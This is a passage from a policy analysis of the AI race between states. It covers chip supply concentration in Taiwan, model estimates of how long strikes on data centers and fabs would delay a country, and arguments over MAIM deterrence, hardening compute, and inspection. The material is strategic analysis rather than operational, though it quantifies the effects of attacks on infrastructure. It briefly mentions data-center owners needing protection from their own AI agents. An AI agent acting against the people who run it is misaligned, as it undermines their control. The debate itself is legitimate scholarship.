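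Losing some of these stages would reduce chip supply sooner than losing others. If TSMC's fabs closed, deliveries of new AI chips would stop within months, once customers had received the chips already in production. If ASML stopped shipping machines, existing fabs could keep working for some time, and the main effect would be to delay new ones.

A state that lost its AI chips in an attack could not simply order more, however much it was willing to pay, because the industry has no spare capacity. TSMC's most heavily used AI production lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has put off maintenance. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Memory is also scarce, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

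It could take chips meant for someone else, though. Smartphones have historically used much more of TSMC's advanced capacity than AI has, and AI companies grew by outbidding phone makers for it. A chip designer can also redirect its own share. In March 2026, after sales of its H200 chip to China stalled, Nvidia switched that capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had ordered. Memory is harder to redirect because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to CNAS.

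### Production outside Taiwan

The United States has pressed Taiwan to reduce the concentration of chipmaking on the island, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026). TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. Its plans include six logic-chip fabs and two packaging plants, and in July 2026 it said it intended to build several more of each.

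The dates in the table below come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій* and TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometers, and a smaller number means a newer process.

| TSMC fab | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arizona, first | Making 4-nanometer chips since late 2024 |
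| Arizona, second | Built; 3-nanometer mass production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | Equipment due to arrive in September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth | Site preparation had begun by July |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second | Under construction; 3-nanometer production due in 2028 |

TSMC plans to start mass production in Dresden, Germany, in 2027, but that fab will make older types of chips. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (December 2026) reported that TSMC had started building its latest Arizona fab.

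If Taiwan's fabs stopped today, TSMC's Arizona plant could still make 4-nanometer chips. They would be a generation behind Vera Rubin, which uses the 3-nanometer process, but still useful for AI. Finishing them could be a problem, since TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC had sent the first Arizona chips to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Until packaging plants elsewhere can handle the volume, losing Taiwan would also delay chips made in America.

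Taiwan's share of advanced chip production will fall only slowly. TSMC intends to make 30 percent of its chips at 2 nanometers and below in Arizona, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* expects Taiwan to keep producing most of them. TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it plans another 3-nanometer fab. 聯合新聞網's *SEMI美洲總裁：美最先進半導體占比至2030年代末上看4成* carries a Central News Agency interview with Joe Stockunas, who heads the Americas branch of the trade association SEMI. He said the United States could have 40 percent of the world's most advanced chip capacity by the late 2030s, counting new fabs in Texas, if it can find enough workers. Any race to superintelligence that ends before then will depend heavily on Taiwan.

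### How quickly deliveries make up for a strike

Suppose a country's installed compute doubles every *T* months, and a strike destroys a fraction *f* of it. Deliveries of new chips continue as planned. From then on, the country always has less compute than it would have had, by the amount the strike destroyed. Measured in units of the stock just before the strike, its compute after *t* months is:

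2^(*t*/*T*) − *f*

Without the strike, it would reach *K* times the original stock after *T* × log₂(*K*) months. With the strike, it gets there after *T* × log₂(*K* + *f*) months. The difference between the two is the delay:

*T* × log₂(1 + *f*/*K*)

The table gives the delay in months when compute doubles every year.

| Compute needed, relative to the stock before the strike | 50% destroyed | 90% destroyed |
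|---|---|---|
| The same amount (*K* = 1) | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| Twice as much (*K* = 2) | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Four times as much (*K* = 4) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Eight times as much (*K* = 8) | 1.0 | 1.8 |

A strike that destroys 90 percent of a country's compute delays a project that needs four times the original stock by only three and a half months, because new deliveries soon become much larger than the amount lost. Faster growth shortens the delay. CNAS says production of AI compute is growing more than threefold a year. If a country's stock tripled every year, it would double about every 7.6 months, and the delay would shrink to about two months.

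This depends on chips continuing to arrive. The next table again assumes a 90 percent loss, yearly doubling and a project that needs four times the original stock.

| Deliveries after the strike | Delay |
|---|---|
| Continue as planned | 3.5 months |
| Stop for two years, then resume where they left off | 27.5 months |
| Continue at a tenth of the planned amount | About 40 months |
| Never resume | The country never reaches the target |

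Better algorithms make the last result less severe. Suppose algorithmic efficiency also doubles every year, and the project needs 16 times today's effective compute. Without a strike, it gets there in two years, with four times the chips and four times the efficiency. A 90 percent strike adds about two months if chip deliveries continue. If no new chips ever arrive, algorithms must become 160 times as efficient to reach the target on the surviving tenth of the chips. That takes about 7.3 years, a delay of a little over five years, assuming research continues at the same pace with far fewer chips.

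### A model of strikes on AI compute

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* (2026) is the most detailed published attempt to estimate such delays. It models physical attacks on either country's compute and on the chip supply. The model quantifies the possibility of rebuilding after an attack, which Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford raised in their criticism of MAIM. Delaney mentored the project, so the model isn't an entirely independent test of that possibility.

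The author begins with a target, such as the effective compute needed to train an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, or a superintelligence. Both targets come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model then compares when a country reaches the target with and without an attack. It has three main inputs:

- Romeo Dean's forecast of global compute supplies the growth rate.
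- Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and leading models supply each country's share and the way it divides its compute among sites. The author starts China at about 14 percent of the world total and lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will partly close off imports, smuggling and remote access.
- The AI Futures Project's model of software progress supplies the algorithmic gains, which depend on how much compute researchers have for experiments.

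The author then varies how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also attacks the chip supply, and whether it keeps attacking.

| Attack | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One strike on data centers, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute | Very little delay, because so much new compute keeps arriving |
| One strike on the chip supply | A maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but much less effect late in the race |
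| One strike on both | A similar maximum delay that fades more slowly as the race goes on |
| Strikes on both, followed by the destruction of 90 percent of new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

The first result agrees with the simple formula. The second reflects how few fabs and packaging plants make AI chips. The author estimates that losing them would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if ASML and the memory makers were unharmed. Sustained attacks reduce supply further by also destroying chips that are still produced. If only a tenth of the planned chips leave the factories and the attacker destroys 90 percent of those, 1 percent of the planned deliveries remain.

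Overall, the author estimates that physical attacks would delay AI by roughly one to five years, which in the terms used for MAIM is delay but not denial. For attacks in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. These figures are for very large campaigns, since most of a country's compute occupies a few dozen sites.

### Why attacks on the chip supply work best early

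An attack on the chip supply affects only chips that the victim hasn't yet received. Early in a race, those are nearly all the chips it will need. The table shows how that share changes if installed compute doubles every year.

| Time before the country has the compute it needs | Share of that compute not yet delivered |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 94% |
| 2 years | 75% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 6 months | 29% |

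Closing the fabs four years out would cut off almost the whole project. Six months out, the country already has 71 percent of the chips it needs and could probably go ahead with a somewhat smaller or slower version, so the attacker would have to strike the data centers instead.

An attack on the fabs would achieve the most long before there is clear evidence that superintelligence is coming, and much less by the time a model alarms everyone. But four years before superintelligence, a government would have to risk a war over chips that most people expect to go into ordinary commercial data centers. It might also be wrong about how soon superintelligence will arrive, or whether it will arrive at all.

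A blockade of Taiwan might seem milder than bombing the fabs, since a state could lift it if negotiations succeeded, but the author warns that it could backfire by frightening the American government into giving one developer most of the country's existing chips.

### Giving surviving compute to one developer

Many companies own AI chips, and most of them serve customers or train ordinary models. After an attack, a government could take these chips over for its leading AI project. The author assumes that the leading developer receives 90 percent of the surviving compute and 90 percent of all later deliveries, and uses all of it for AI research. In the model, this reallocation nearly cancels the effect of a single strike that hits both data centers and the chip supply.

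Suppose the leading developer has 25 percent of the country's compute before an attack that hits every company equally.

| National compute destroyed | Developer's compute after receiving 90% of the rest | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% of the original national total | 1.8 times as much |
| 72% | About 25% | About the same |
| 90% | 9% | About a third as much |

An attacker that destroyed half the country's compute would therefore leave the leading developer with nearly twice as many chips as it had before. To set the developer back, the attacker would have to destroy more than about 72 percent of the country's compute. The developer would gain further if it stopped serving customers and used those chips for research.

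This is probably too optimistic for the defender. The surviving chips would come from different makers and sit in many buildings, often without the fast links that a frontier training run needs. Low-communication training would help, and so would moving the chips, but both take time. Meanwhile, the developer could use the chips for separate experiments and AI research assistants. The economy would suffer because banks, hospitals and other businesses would lose computing they rely on.

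A country gains less from centralizing the compute that survives an attack if its compute was already centralized. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will combine its resources in huge clusters, with 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese developer can come close to the American ones. If that developer had 70 percent of China's compute, an attack that destroyed just over 22 percent of the country's total would leave it with less compute than before, even if it then received 90 percent of what survived.

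### Differences between the United States and China

The author concludes that such an attack would be extremely difficult for the United States to carry out on China, and almost impossible for China to carry out on the United States. China would have many more sites to destroy, and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home. American retaliation could then leave China further behind than it was before the attack.

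The gap in compute is a large part of the problem. Suppose the United States has 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 9 percent. China would have to destroy 87 percent of the American stock to reduce it to the size of its own. If both countries' deliveries then continued as planned, at the rate that had been doubling their stocks every year before the attack, the United States would be nearly 40 percent ahead again after one month.

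China would also damage its own supply by attacking the fabs in Taiwan. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says China does not produce enough high-quality chips and that its leading companies still rely on American-designed chips, sometimes by renting computing in other countries. TSMC makes most of those chips. The author considers China's control of rare earth minerals a weaker form of pressure, since the United States could get more of them from Australia, Canada and its own mines.

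Still, the paper's conclusion applies better to American data centers than to the American chip supply. China could interrupt chip deliveries to the United States from Taiwan, which is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast, without attacking the American mainland, though it would still risk a war. The United States has no comparable option against China's fabs because they are on the Chinese mainland, although export controls already limit what those fabs can make.

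Cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan will become less useful to China as TSMC expands in Arizona. If the third fab and the packaging plants open on schedule, an interruption in Taiwan around the end of the decade would leave the United States with a substantial supply of recent chips. An interruption in 2027 would leave it with far fewer. A long interruption might resemble Russia's situation, where sanctions make it hard for Yandex to replace its American chips.

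### How far to trust the estimates

The model's results depend heavily on software progress, because algorithmic gains eventually make up for a shortage of chips. A country that has lost 90 percent of its compute and receives no more would return to its original effective compute in 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, 3.3 years if it doubles, and 5.7 years if it grows by half. The AI Futures Project expects AI itself to speed up AI research. Anyone who doubts this would expect longer delays than the model gives.

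In the model, losing compute also slows software progress, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. But that relationship is drawn from years of rapid growth, and nobody knows whether it would hold after a collapse, since no AI industry has ever lost 90 percent of its compute. Researchers might become more inventive when chips are scarce, or they might be unable to test the ideas that matter most at large scale.

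The estimates also assume that the country pays whatever it takes to keep to its original building schedule. The author acknowledges that investors and insurers would be reluctant to fund data centers that an enemy might bomb, so the government would probably have to step in. Most large AI projects in the Gulf continued after the Iranian strikes, but those strikes destroyed only a small part of the region's computing. The assumption also conflicts with giving every surviving chip to research, because a developer that stops serving customers loses the income that would have paid for its next data center.

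The model omits power equipment and staff. Chips already on order normally have new sites ready for them, so they could still be used after a strike on older sites. If the attacker also damaged the new sites' electrical equipment, the chips might sit in warehouses while the owner waited up to four years for a large transformer. Losing a few dozen experienced engineers could also delay a project that had plenty of chips. Both omissions make the model underestimate the delay from an attacker who targets more than chips. But if an attack only cuts off electricity, the owner may be able to move the chips.

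The number of targets may be the biggest practical obstacle for the attacker. Suppose a country divides its compute equally among 40 sites, and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, the attacker destroys 32 sites. It has only about an 8 percent chance of destroying at least 36, or 90 percent of the compute. Many sites also have several buildings, each of which might need a separate attack.

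How much it matters if an attack partly fails depends on the chip supply. If deliveries continue, destroying 80 percent of the chips instead of 90 percent only shortens the delay from 3.5 months to 3.2 for a project that needs four times the original compute. If deliveries stop, the same difference leaves the defender with twice as many chips, perhaps for years. Protecting a few extra data centers is therefore most valuable to a country that expects to lose its chip supply.

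### Whether a delay of a few years is enough

A state that attacks to overtake its rival gains only the difference between the two countries' delays. If an attack on the fabs set the United States back 24 months and China 18, because both use chips made there, China would gain six months, just enough to erase a six-month American lead. An attack on American data centers alone would harm China less, but according to the model it would also delay the United States much less.

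A state that fears superintelligence in anyone's hands can count the whole delay as a gain. Two years might be enough to negotiate limits or to make progress on controlling advanced AI. The author calls such delays low-quality because the victim would spend the time preparing to race again under military protection, and would have good reason to distrust the attacker. Despite this serious drawback, a government that believed it was about to lose its independence might still prefer a tense two-year delay to no delay.

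The threat of delay may be more useful than the attack itself. Suppose the leading state has a six-month lead and thinks a bid for monopoly has a 50 percent chance of provoking an attack that would set it back three years. Its expected delay is 18 months, three times its lead, so it has a reason to bargain even though no attack could stop it permanently. The threat works only if bargaining offers the leader a better outcome than racing. If the leader expects its rival to race regardless, it may accept the risk and build as quickly as it can.

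The threat also weakens over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually let developers go beyond the current frontier without large data centers. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year and the energy efficiency of chips doubles every two, a training run that needs 1 gigawatt today would need about 5.5 megawatts in five years. That is little enough for one of the small underground data centers that experts expect in Russia.

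If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, attacks on large sites can delay the danger only until small sites can reach that level. If the danger is that one state gets far ahead of the others, large sites will still matter, because a state with a gigawatt will always be able to do more than a state with 5.5 megawatts and the same algorithms. Attacks could then preserve the balance for as long as the attacker could repeat them and was willing to risk starting a war.

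## Whether protecting compute looks like a bid for monopoly

Protecting an AI site makes it harder for a rival to destroy, but it may also change what the rival believes about the owner's plans. A government that sees another country bury its largest data center has to guess whether the owner is worried about drones or is planning a monopoly bid and wants the site out of reach before anyone reacts. If the rival suspects a monopoly bid, the protection could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

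### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, even if nobody intends it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that a household can bar its windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states often have no equivalent defense. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

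Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on whether attack is easier than defense and whether a state can tell its neighbor's defensive preparations from offensive ones. These two conditions give four possible situations:

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous; even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
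| Preparations look different | Aggression is possible, but it gives warning | Safest |

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the civilian and military uses of AI are closely mixed and often work in the same way. A site that trains shopping assistants could have the same kinds of chips, power lines and cooling towers as one that trains a superintelligence.

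Jervis considers fortifications the clearest example of a defensive measure, because a fort can't be used to invade anyone. But he adds that "criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests." According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not come to their aid, and would change their foreign policies. The forts were no danger to France itself, but they made it easier for Germany to threaten other countries. A hardened data center could similarly give a state time to finish a project that its rivals would otherwise stop.

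### What rivals might infer from burial, dispersal and secrecy

States look for actions that a peaceful country would have no reason to take. Jervis gives the example of roads and railways near a border, which alarm neighbors more if they have no commercial value. By that test, deep burial is the most suspicious way to protect an AI site. It might add more than 10 percent to the cost and a year or more to construction, and few companies would accept that for commercial reasons.

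Dispersal can make an attack much harder, but it is easier to explain than a bunker because companies already spread training over several sites when they can't get enough power in one place. A rival might therefore worry less about a dozen ordinary campuses than about one bunker, even if the campuses protect the project better.

Secrecy is harder to justify because it hides evidence that might reassure a rival. It is also of limited use for frontier training, since large sites are easy to see and small hidden ones are inefficient. Rivals could still find out about a secret project without understanding it.

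Strong computer security has an obvious innocent purpose, stopping theft, but it could still make a crisis more violent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to improve their cyberattacks on AI projects so that they don't have to resort to bombing. If a project became immune to hacking and insiders but not to missiles, a worried rival would have to choose between an open attack and doing nothing.

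### The comparison with missile defense

Hendrycks and his coauthors compare hardened data centers to anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. During the Cold War, each superpower hesitated to attack because the other could destroy its cities in return. A shield over one side's cities would have removed that side's reason to hesitate. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their people undefended, limiting each country to two protected areas with up to 100 interceptors per area. Two years later they reduced the limit to one area each.

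For a similar reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their largest AI projects exposed, and they propose formal understandings not to fortify data centers. They think fortification would be unwise and enormously expensive, and they warn that even a rumor of it could convince rivals that a state was about to gamble on a monopoly bid. They also propose building large data centers in remote areas, so that an attack would not endanger a city, and letting rivals observe them. They compare such observation to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory.

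The treaty limited defenses without banning them, and an AI agreement could do the same by allowing nets, guards and ordinary concrete while forbidding burial under deep rock. The sites would then be fairly safe from terrorists and small drones but not from a major power. Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion about computer security. They add that mutual sabotage keeps the peace only while rivals can both see and damage each other's projects. They think rivals can probably do both today, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they say this could change.

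The bargain would be less equal than the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each superpower then had enough missiles to destroy the other, so both gave up roughly the same protection. In AI, the country with more compute and better models would leave more at risk. It might reasonably ask for something in return, such as limits on its rival's theft of model weights.

Treaties can also end, as the ABM Treaty did after the United States withdrew in 2002. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that the withdrawal and American missile defenses appear to have encouraged Russia to develop weapons that such defenses can't stop. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances. A state that hardened its data centers might similarly encourage its rival to look for another way to hurt it.

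### Fordow and the zone of immunity

Israel's argument about Fordow, the enrichment plant inside an Iranian mountain, shows how burying a facility can create a deadline for attacking it. In early 2012, as Iran was starting to enrich uranium there, Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that the Iranian program was about to enter a "zone of immunity," with so much of it deep underground that an Israeli attack could no longer stop it. If Israel waited for Iran to decide to build a weapon, it might be unable to respond. By this reasoning, any attack had to come while it could still work, even if Iran had not yet done anything to justify one.

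Each possible attacker had a different deadline. The United States had heavier bombs than Israel, so it could wait longer, and American officials urged Israel to wait as well. Hardening therefore puts the rival with the weakest weapons under the most pressure to attack early, provided that an early attack has some chance of success.

Israel did not attack in 2012. In 2015, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium at its underground Fordow plant for 15 years and to accept closer inspections. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran resumed enrichment at the plant the next year, and American bombers struck it in June 2025. Burying the plant had increased the pressure to attack it but had not made an attack inevitable. While the agreement lasted, the plant's depth mattered less because Iran had stopped enriching uranium there and inspectors could confirm it.

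A buried AI site would also give rivals a long warning. Hendrycks and colleagues say that building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and that a rival could sabotage the project before it was finished. If an ordinary site takes two years, a buried one could take six to ten. The bunker builder Larry Hall estimates a little over three years, but even that would give a rival plenty of time to notice the work and decide whether to stop it.

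### The case that protection reduces the danger

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He argues that nuclear peace came from forces that could survive an attack. Each superpower had missiles in hardened silos and on hidden submarines, so neither could win by striking first, and neither had to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. In his view, "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" (mutual assured destruction), because it relies on a constant threat to attack first to keep the peace.

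He proposes that the United States hide, disperse, harden and defend parts of its AI infrastructure. He also proposes formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence about those projects, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

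Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. They say explicitly that their strategy is not meant to win the race, whereas the people who want a fortified national project mostly want it for that purpose.

Jervis also provides some support for this side, because a state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions, while Austria, surrounded by strong neighbors, had to worry about every disturbance. If both the United States and China could keep their most important AI services running after an attack, each might be calmer about the other's plans.

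Mazarr's proposal depends heavily on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. If so, a rival loses little by letting a protected project continue for another month. If one project could suddenly leap far ahead, each month would matter a great deal, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders might expect a sudden leap even if he is right that there won't be one. Under his plan, both countries would also hide parts of their AI infrastructure while trying to learn as much as possible about each other's.

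### Whether compute resembles missiles or a missile shield

In nuclear strategy, protection can be reassuring or alarming depending on what it protects. Jervis notes that some arms control supporters opposed ABM systems around cities but favored them around missile silos. Protecting silos preserved a country's ability to retaliate, whereas protecting cities might have let it attack without being punished.

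Chips used for frontier training can produce better models every month if they are protected, whereas a missile in a silo sits unused until a war and doesn't become more powerful by being kept safe. The balance between two countries can therefore change while neither attacks the other, and protecting the leader's data centers preserves its chance to get further ahead.

Hardening a data center also removes less of the temptation to strike first than hardening a missile silo does. The owner of vulnerable missiles may want to fire them before an enemy destroys them, but a data center usually isn't a weapon that its owner could use first. If it ran cyberattacks or helped command an army, its owner might use those abilities early for fear of losing them. Protecting the chips would then make a crisis safer, as hardening silos did.

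The comparison with a missile shield is also imperfect. A working shield directly weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, while a protected AI project does so only if it produces something that can defeat nuclear forces. Fearon thinks this is unlikely because an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, in an operation it could never test. He concludes that a country has less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from reaching advanced AI first. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such a breakthrough could be enough to cause an attack.

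An enrichment plant may be the closest comparison to a frontier training site. Both produce something with peaceful and dangerous uses, and neither is a weapon by itself. International inspectors were already visiting Fordow when Barak gave his warning. They could report what the plant was producing, but not what Iran would decide to do with it.

It also matters whether one country or both have protection. If only the leader's sites are secure, the leader can sabotage its rival with little fear of being sabotaged in return. Jervis warns that a state with such one-sided security has a base from which to exploit others. If both countries protect their sites, neither can easily stop the other, but the one with less compute still has to accept being behind.

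### When a rival would attack without waiting for proof

A simple calculation shows how hardening data centers could provoke an early attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to a rival. The calculation covers only attacks meant to deny a rival those advantages.

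Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability *q* that a project is a monopoly bid. If the bid succeeds, the rival loses *L*. An attack makes the rival worse off by *c*, which includes the risk of retaliation. The attack succeeds with probability *s*₀ now, or *s*₁ after the owner hardens the site. The rival can attack now, or wait for proof and attack only if the project turns out to be a monopoly bid.

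If it attacks now, it pays *c* for certain and still loses *L* if the project was a bid and the attack failed:

*c* + *q*(1 − *s*₀)*L*

If it waits, it pays for an attack only when the project is a bid, but that attack is less likely to succeed:

*q*[*c* + (1 − *s*₁)*L*]

Attacking now costs less on average when:

*c*(1 − *q*) < *q*(*s*₀ − *s*₁)*L*

The left side is the cost of attacking a harmless project. The right side is the benefit of attacking while the site is still vulnerable. If *L* = 100, *c* = 15, *s*₀ = 0.8 and *s*₁ = 0.2, the rival should attack now if *q* is above 0.2. At *q* = 0.25, the average cost is 20 for attacking now and 23.75 for waiting. If the owner doesn't harden the site, the chance of success stays at 0.8 and the average cost of waiting falls to 8.75. Waiting is then better unless the rival is already certain that the project is harmful.

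The threshold falls as hardening becomes more effective:

| Chance that a later attack succeeds | Attack now if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| 80% (no hardening) | Never |
| 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 0% | 19% |

The formula assumes that a later attack would still be worthwhile, which requires *s*₁*L* to be greater than *c*. This holds in the main example, where 20 is greater than 15. If a later attack had less than a 15 percent chance of success, the rival would never launch it. The rival would then choose between attacking now and not attacking at all, and the threshold would be *c* divided by *s*₀*L*, or about 19 percent.

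The danger comes from the difference between *s*₀ and *s*₁, so it is greatest while a site is exposed and its owner is visibly making it safer. Once the work is finished, the rival gains nothing by hurrying. If a site is hard to attack from its first day, the rival has no reason to rush, although it may still attack during construction.

The calculation also makes the generous assumptions that the rival would lose as much by attacking now as later, gets only one attempt, and always gets proof of a monopoly bid in time. It counts an attack as a success only if it stops the bid, but most attacks would only delay it. The rival could still consider a delay a success if it left enough time to catch up or negotiate.

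The assumption about proof is the least realistic. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress, because a new algorithm could matter more. If the rival in the example has only a 50 percent chance of getting proof in time, it should attack now whenever *q* is above about 32 percent, even if the owner never hardens the site. Hiding a project can therefore provoke an early attack, just as burying it can. Arnold adds that each side may fear that the other is about to attack, which gives it another reason to attack first.

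An early attack is much less likely under other assumptions. If Fearon is right and the rival would lose only 50 from a successful bid, the threshold in the main example rises to about 38 percent. If retaliation instead raises the loss from attacking from 15 to 60, the threshold rises to 75 percent. If that loss exceeds 80, the rival never attacks. The higher losses seem more realistic for a physical strike between nuclear powers, but the original numbers may be closer for covert sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny.

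The rival's present chance of success matters too. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* describes a physical attack on most American compute as almost impossible for China. If China's chance of success is only 20 percent, further hardening can't reduce it much, and the threshold is 75 percent even if an attack costs only 15. American protection against air attack might then provoke China less than the debate suggests, while a sudden improvement in computer security could remove an option that China actually has.

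### Innocent reasons to harden a site in 2026

Hardening can also raise *q*, because a state planning a monopoly bid has a stronger reason to harden than one that isn't. In the main example, a rational rival attacks only once it has proof of such a bid. An innocent owner is therefore safe even without protecting its site, while a guilty owner expects an attack once the proof arrives and so gains more from protection.

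How much a rival should infer from hardening depends on how often innocent states harden their sites too. Suppose the rival initially sees a 10 percent chance that a state is seeking a monopoly, and a state seeking one would harden its sites 90 percent of the time. If innocent states do so 30 percent of the time, the rival's estimate should rise to 25 percent, above the 20 percent threshold in the main example, but if they do so 80 percent of the time, it should rise only to about 11 percent.

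The 2026 attacks on commercial data centers made it much more common for owners to harden their sites without seeking a monopoly. The attacks are reason enough for the UAE to redesign its largest AI campus, even if it has no plan to dominate the world. Owners also want protection from thieves, terrorists and their own AI agents.

Governments that come to rely on AI have another reason to protect data centers. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority because federal agencies are giving AI systems tasks to carry out without human oversight. If the data centers stopped, the disruption could spread to other critical systems. This is a good argument for protecting the computers that run finished models, but a weaker one for protecting a site that only trains new models.

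These explanations are most convincing when the protection fits the threat. Nets and concrete roofs make sense against attack drones, and a backup in another region makes sense against a regional war. A site under 100 meters of rock in the middle of the United States would be harder to explain as protection against Iran. A government could still have good reasons to build one, but it should expect rivals to ask for those reasons.

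When hardened data centers are common, a rival has more trouble recognizing a real bid for monopoly. Arnold warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or might miss a new type of model and fail to react.

### MIRI's critique of MAIM

The rival must also decide what would count as proof. *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that doesn't necessarily represent the whole institute's views, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A red line is the action that would trigger a response.

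| Condition | Problem for MAIM, according to the essay |
|---|---|
| A state can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | It could get there through many small steps |
| Rivals can monitor the red line | Even developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do |
| States can communicate it clearly | The original proposal doesn't define it precisely |
| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably only slow a project |
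| Rivals are willing to carry it out | Open attacks could lead to a wider war |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | A delay may seem small compared with world dominance |
| The threatened state responds to costs | Fear and ambition could make leaders accept extreme risks |

The essay's strongest objections concern monitoring. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the red line, but AI systems are taking over that research gradually, so there may be no clear day when the line is crossed. Making a model better at programming in general can also make it better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. By the time a rival was sure the line had been crossed, it might have very little time left.

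Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines don't have to be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, and they point out that no rival has taken down its power grid. Laws also use vague standards such as "reasonable" without becoming useless. But vagueness is more dangerous when it is hard to see what the other side is doing. A monopoly bid may look like ordinary commercial research until it is well advanced, whereas an attack on a power grid is obvious once it happens.

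MIRI's author also finds a circular argument in the original proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a rival needs inspections to know when its threat should apply. The rival could avoid this problem by threatening things other than the suspicious project, which the author compares to blackmail. Karl Mueller's approach is less dangerous. He suggests that states could reward restraint, for instance by sharing technology, to give a country a reason to accept inspectors without being threatened.

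The essay also reports that in two tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them. It acknowledges that this is a small sample. It favors earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. These would make deterrence more practical but would also restrict many projects unrelated to a bid for monopoly.

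If rivals can't observe what a model can do, they may rely on visible signs such as excavation, concrete and air defenses. Hardening a data center would then become an unofficial red line, but a poor one, because a cautious owner might build a bunker while a reckless one trained a superintelligence in an ordinary building.

### Signals that could reassure a rival

A signal is useful if an innocent state can send it easily and a state bidding for monopoly can't. Suppose a rival sees a site being hardened and raises its estimate of the chance that the owner is bidding for monopoly to 25 percent. The rival then asks for an inspection, which an innocent owner would accept 80 percent of the time and a guilty one 20 percent of the time. If the owner accepts, the estimate should fall to about 8 percent, even before the inspection begins, and if the owner refuses, it should rise to about 57 percent.

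In practice, innocent owners have good reasons to refuse inspection. Inspectors could learn trade secrets, military secrets or the site's weak points. Vaynman and Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would have to see so much to tell civilian work from military work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could examine the code and report only whether the site was following the agreed rules. They call the idea speculative, and each country would need to be sure the other had not tampered with the inspecting system.

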